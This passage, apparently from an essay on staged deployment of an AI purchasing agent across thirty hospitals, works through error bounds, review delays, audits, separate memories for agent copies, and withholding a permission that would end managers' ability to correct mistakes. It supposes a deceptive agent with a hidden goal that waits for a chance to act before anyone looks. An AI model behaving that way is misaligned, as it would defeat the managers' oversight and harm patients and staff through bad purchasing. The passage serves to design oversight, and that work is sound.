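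At step 2 the agent has its first real encounter with part of the option. Every proposal uses the same form and starts with the same reminder that the managers decide about the rule. A hospital that produces two proposals a week would need almost three years to collect 300, so the managers might pool their records with 29 other hospitals and finish in five weeks. Pooling usefully brings in more varied requests, but Plaut illustrates a risk with a study in which networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from others. Each hospital should therefore check that the pooled record covers the kinds of request its own staff make.

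If all 300 proposals are acceptable, the managers can bound the rate of bad proposals in those circumstances at about 1%. Making an edit is still different from proposing one, so step 3 adds a delay. If managers catch and cancel 95% of bad edits during the day's wait, at most about one edit in 2,000 would go wrong unnoticed. Over a thousand edits across the thirty hospitals, there would still be up to a 39% chance of at least one unnoticed bad edit. That risk may be tolerable if the result is a week of poor purchasing on one ward, but it would be reckless if the result could be permanent.

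None of the figures so far would reassure a manager who suspects that the agent is deceiving them and waiting for an opportunity. Such an agent would also have submitted 300 sensible proposals, and it would have learned which ones the managers reject. Step 4 therefore needs audits as well, because it is the agent's first opportunity to change the whole hospital's purchasing before anyone looks. The managers would also keep the copies' memories separate until they had seen several first edits, so that one hospital's odd decision doesn't become the precedent for the rest.

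Step 5 differs from the others because it would remove the managers' ability to correct a mistake. An agent with a hidden goal would have been waiting for the chance to take this step, but an agent without one might also take it while tidying up permissions after a software fault. Improving the gloves doesn't require this permission, so the managers can leave it out.
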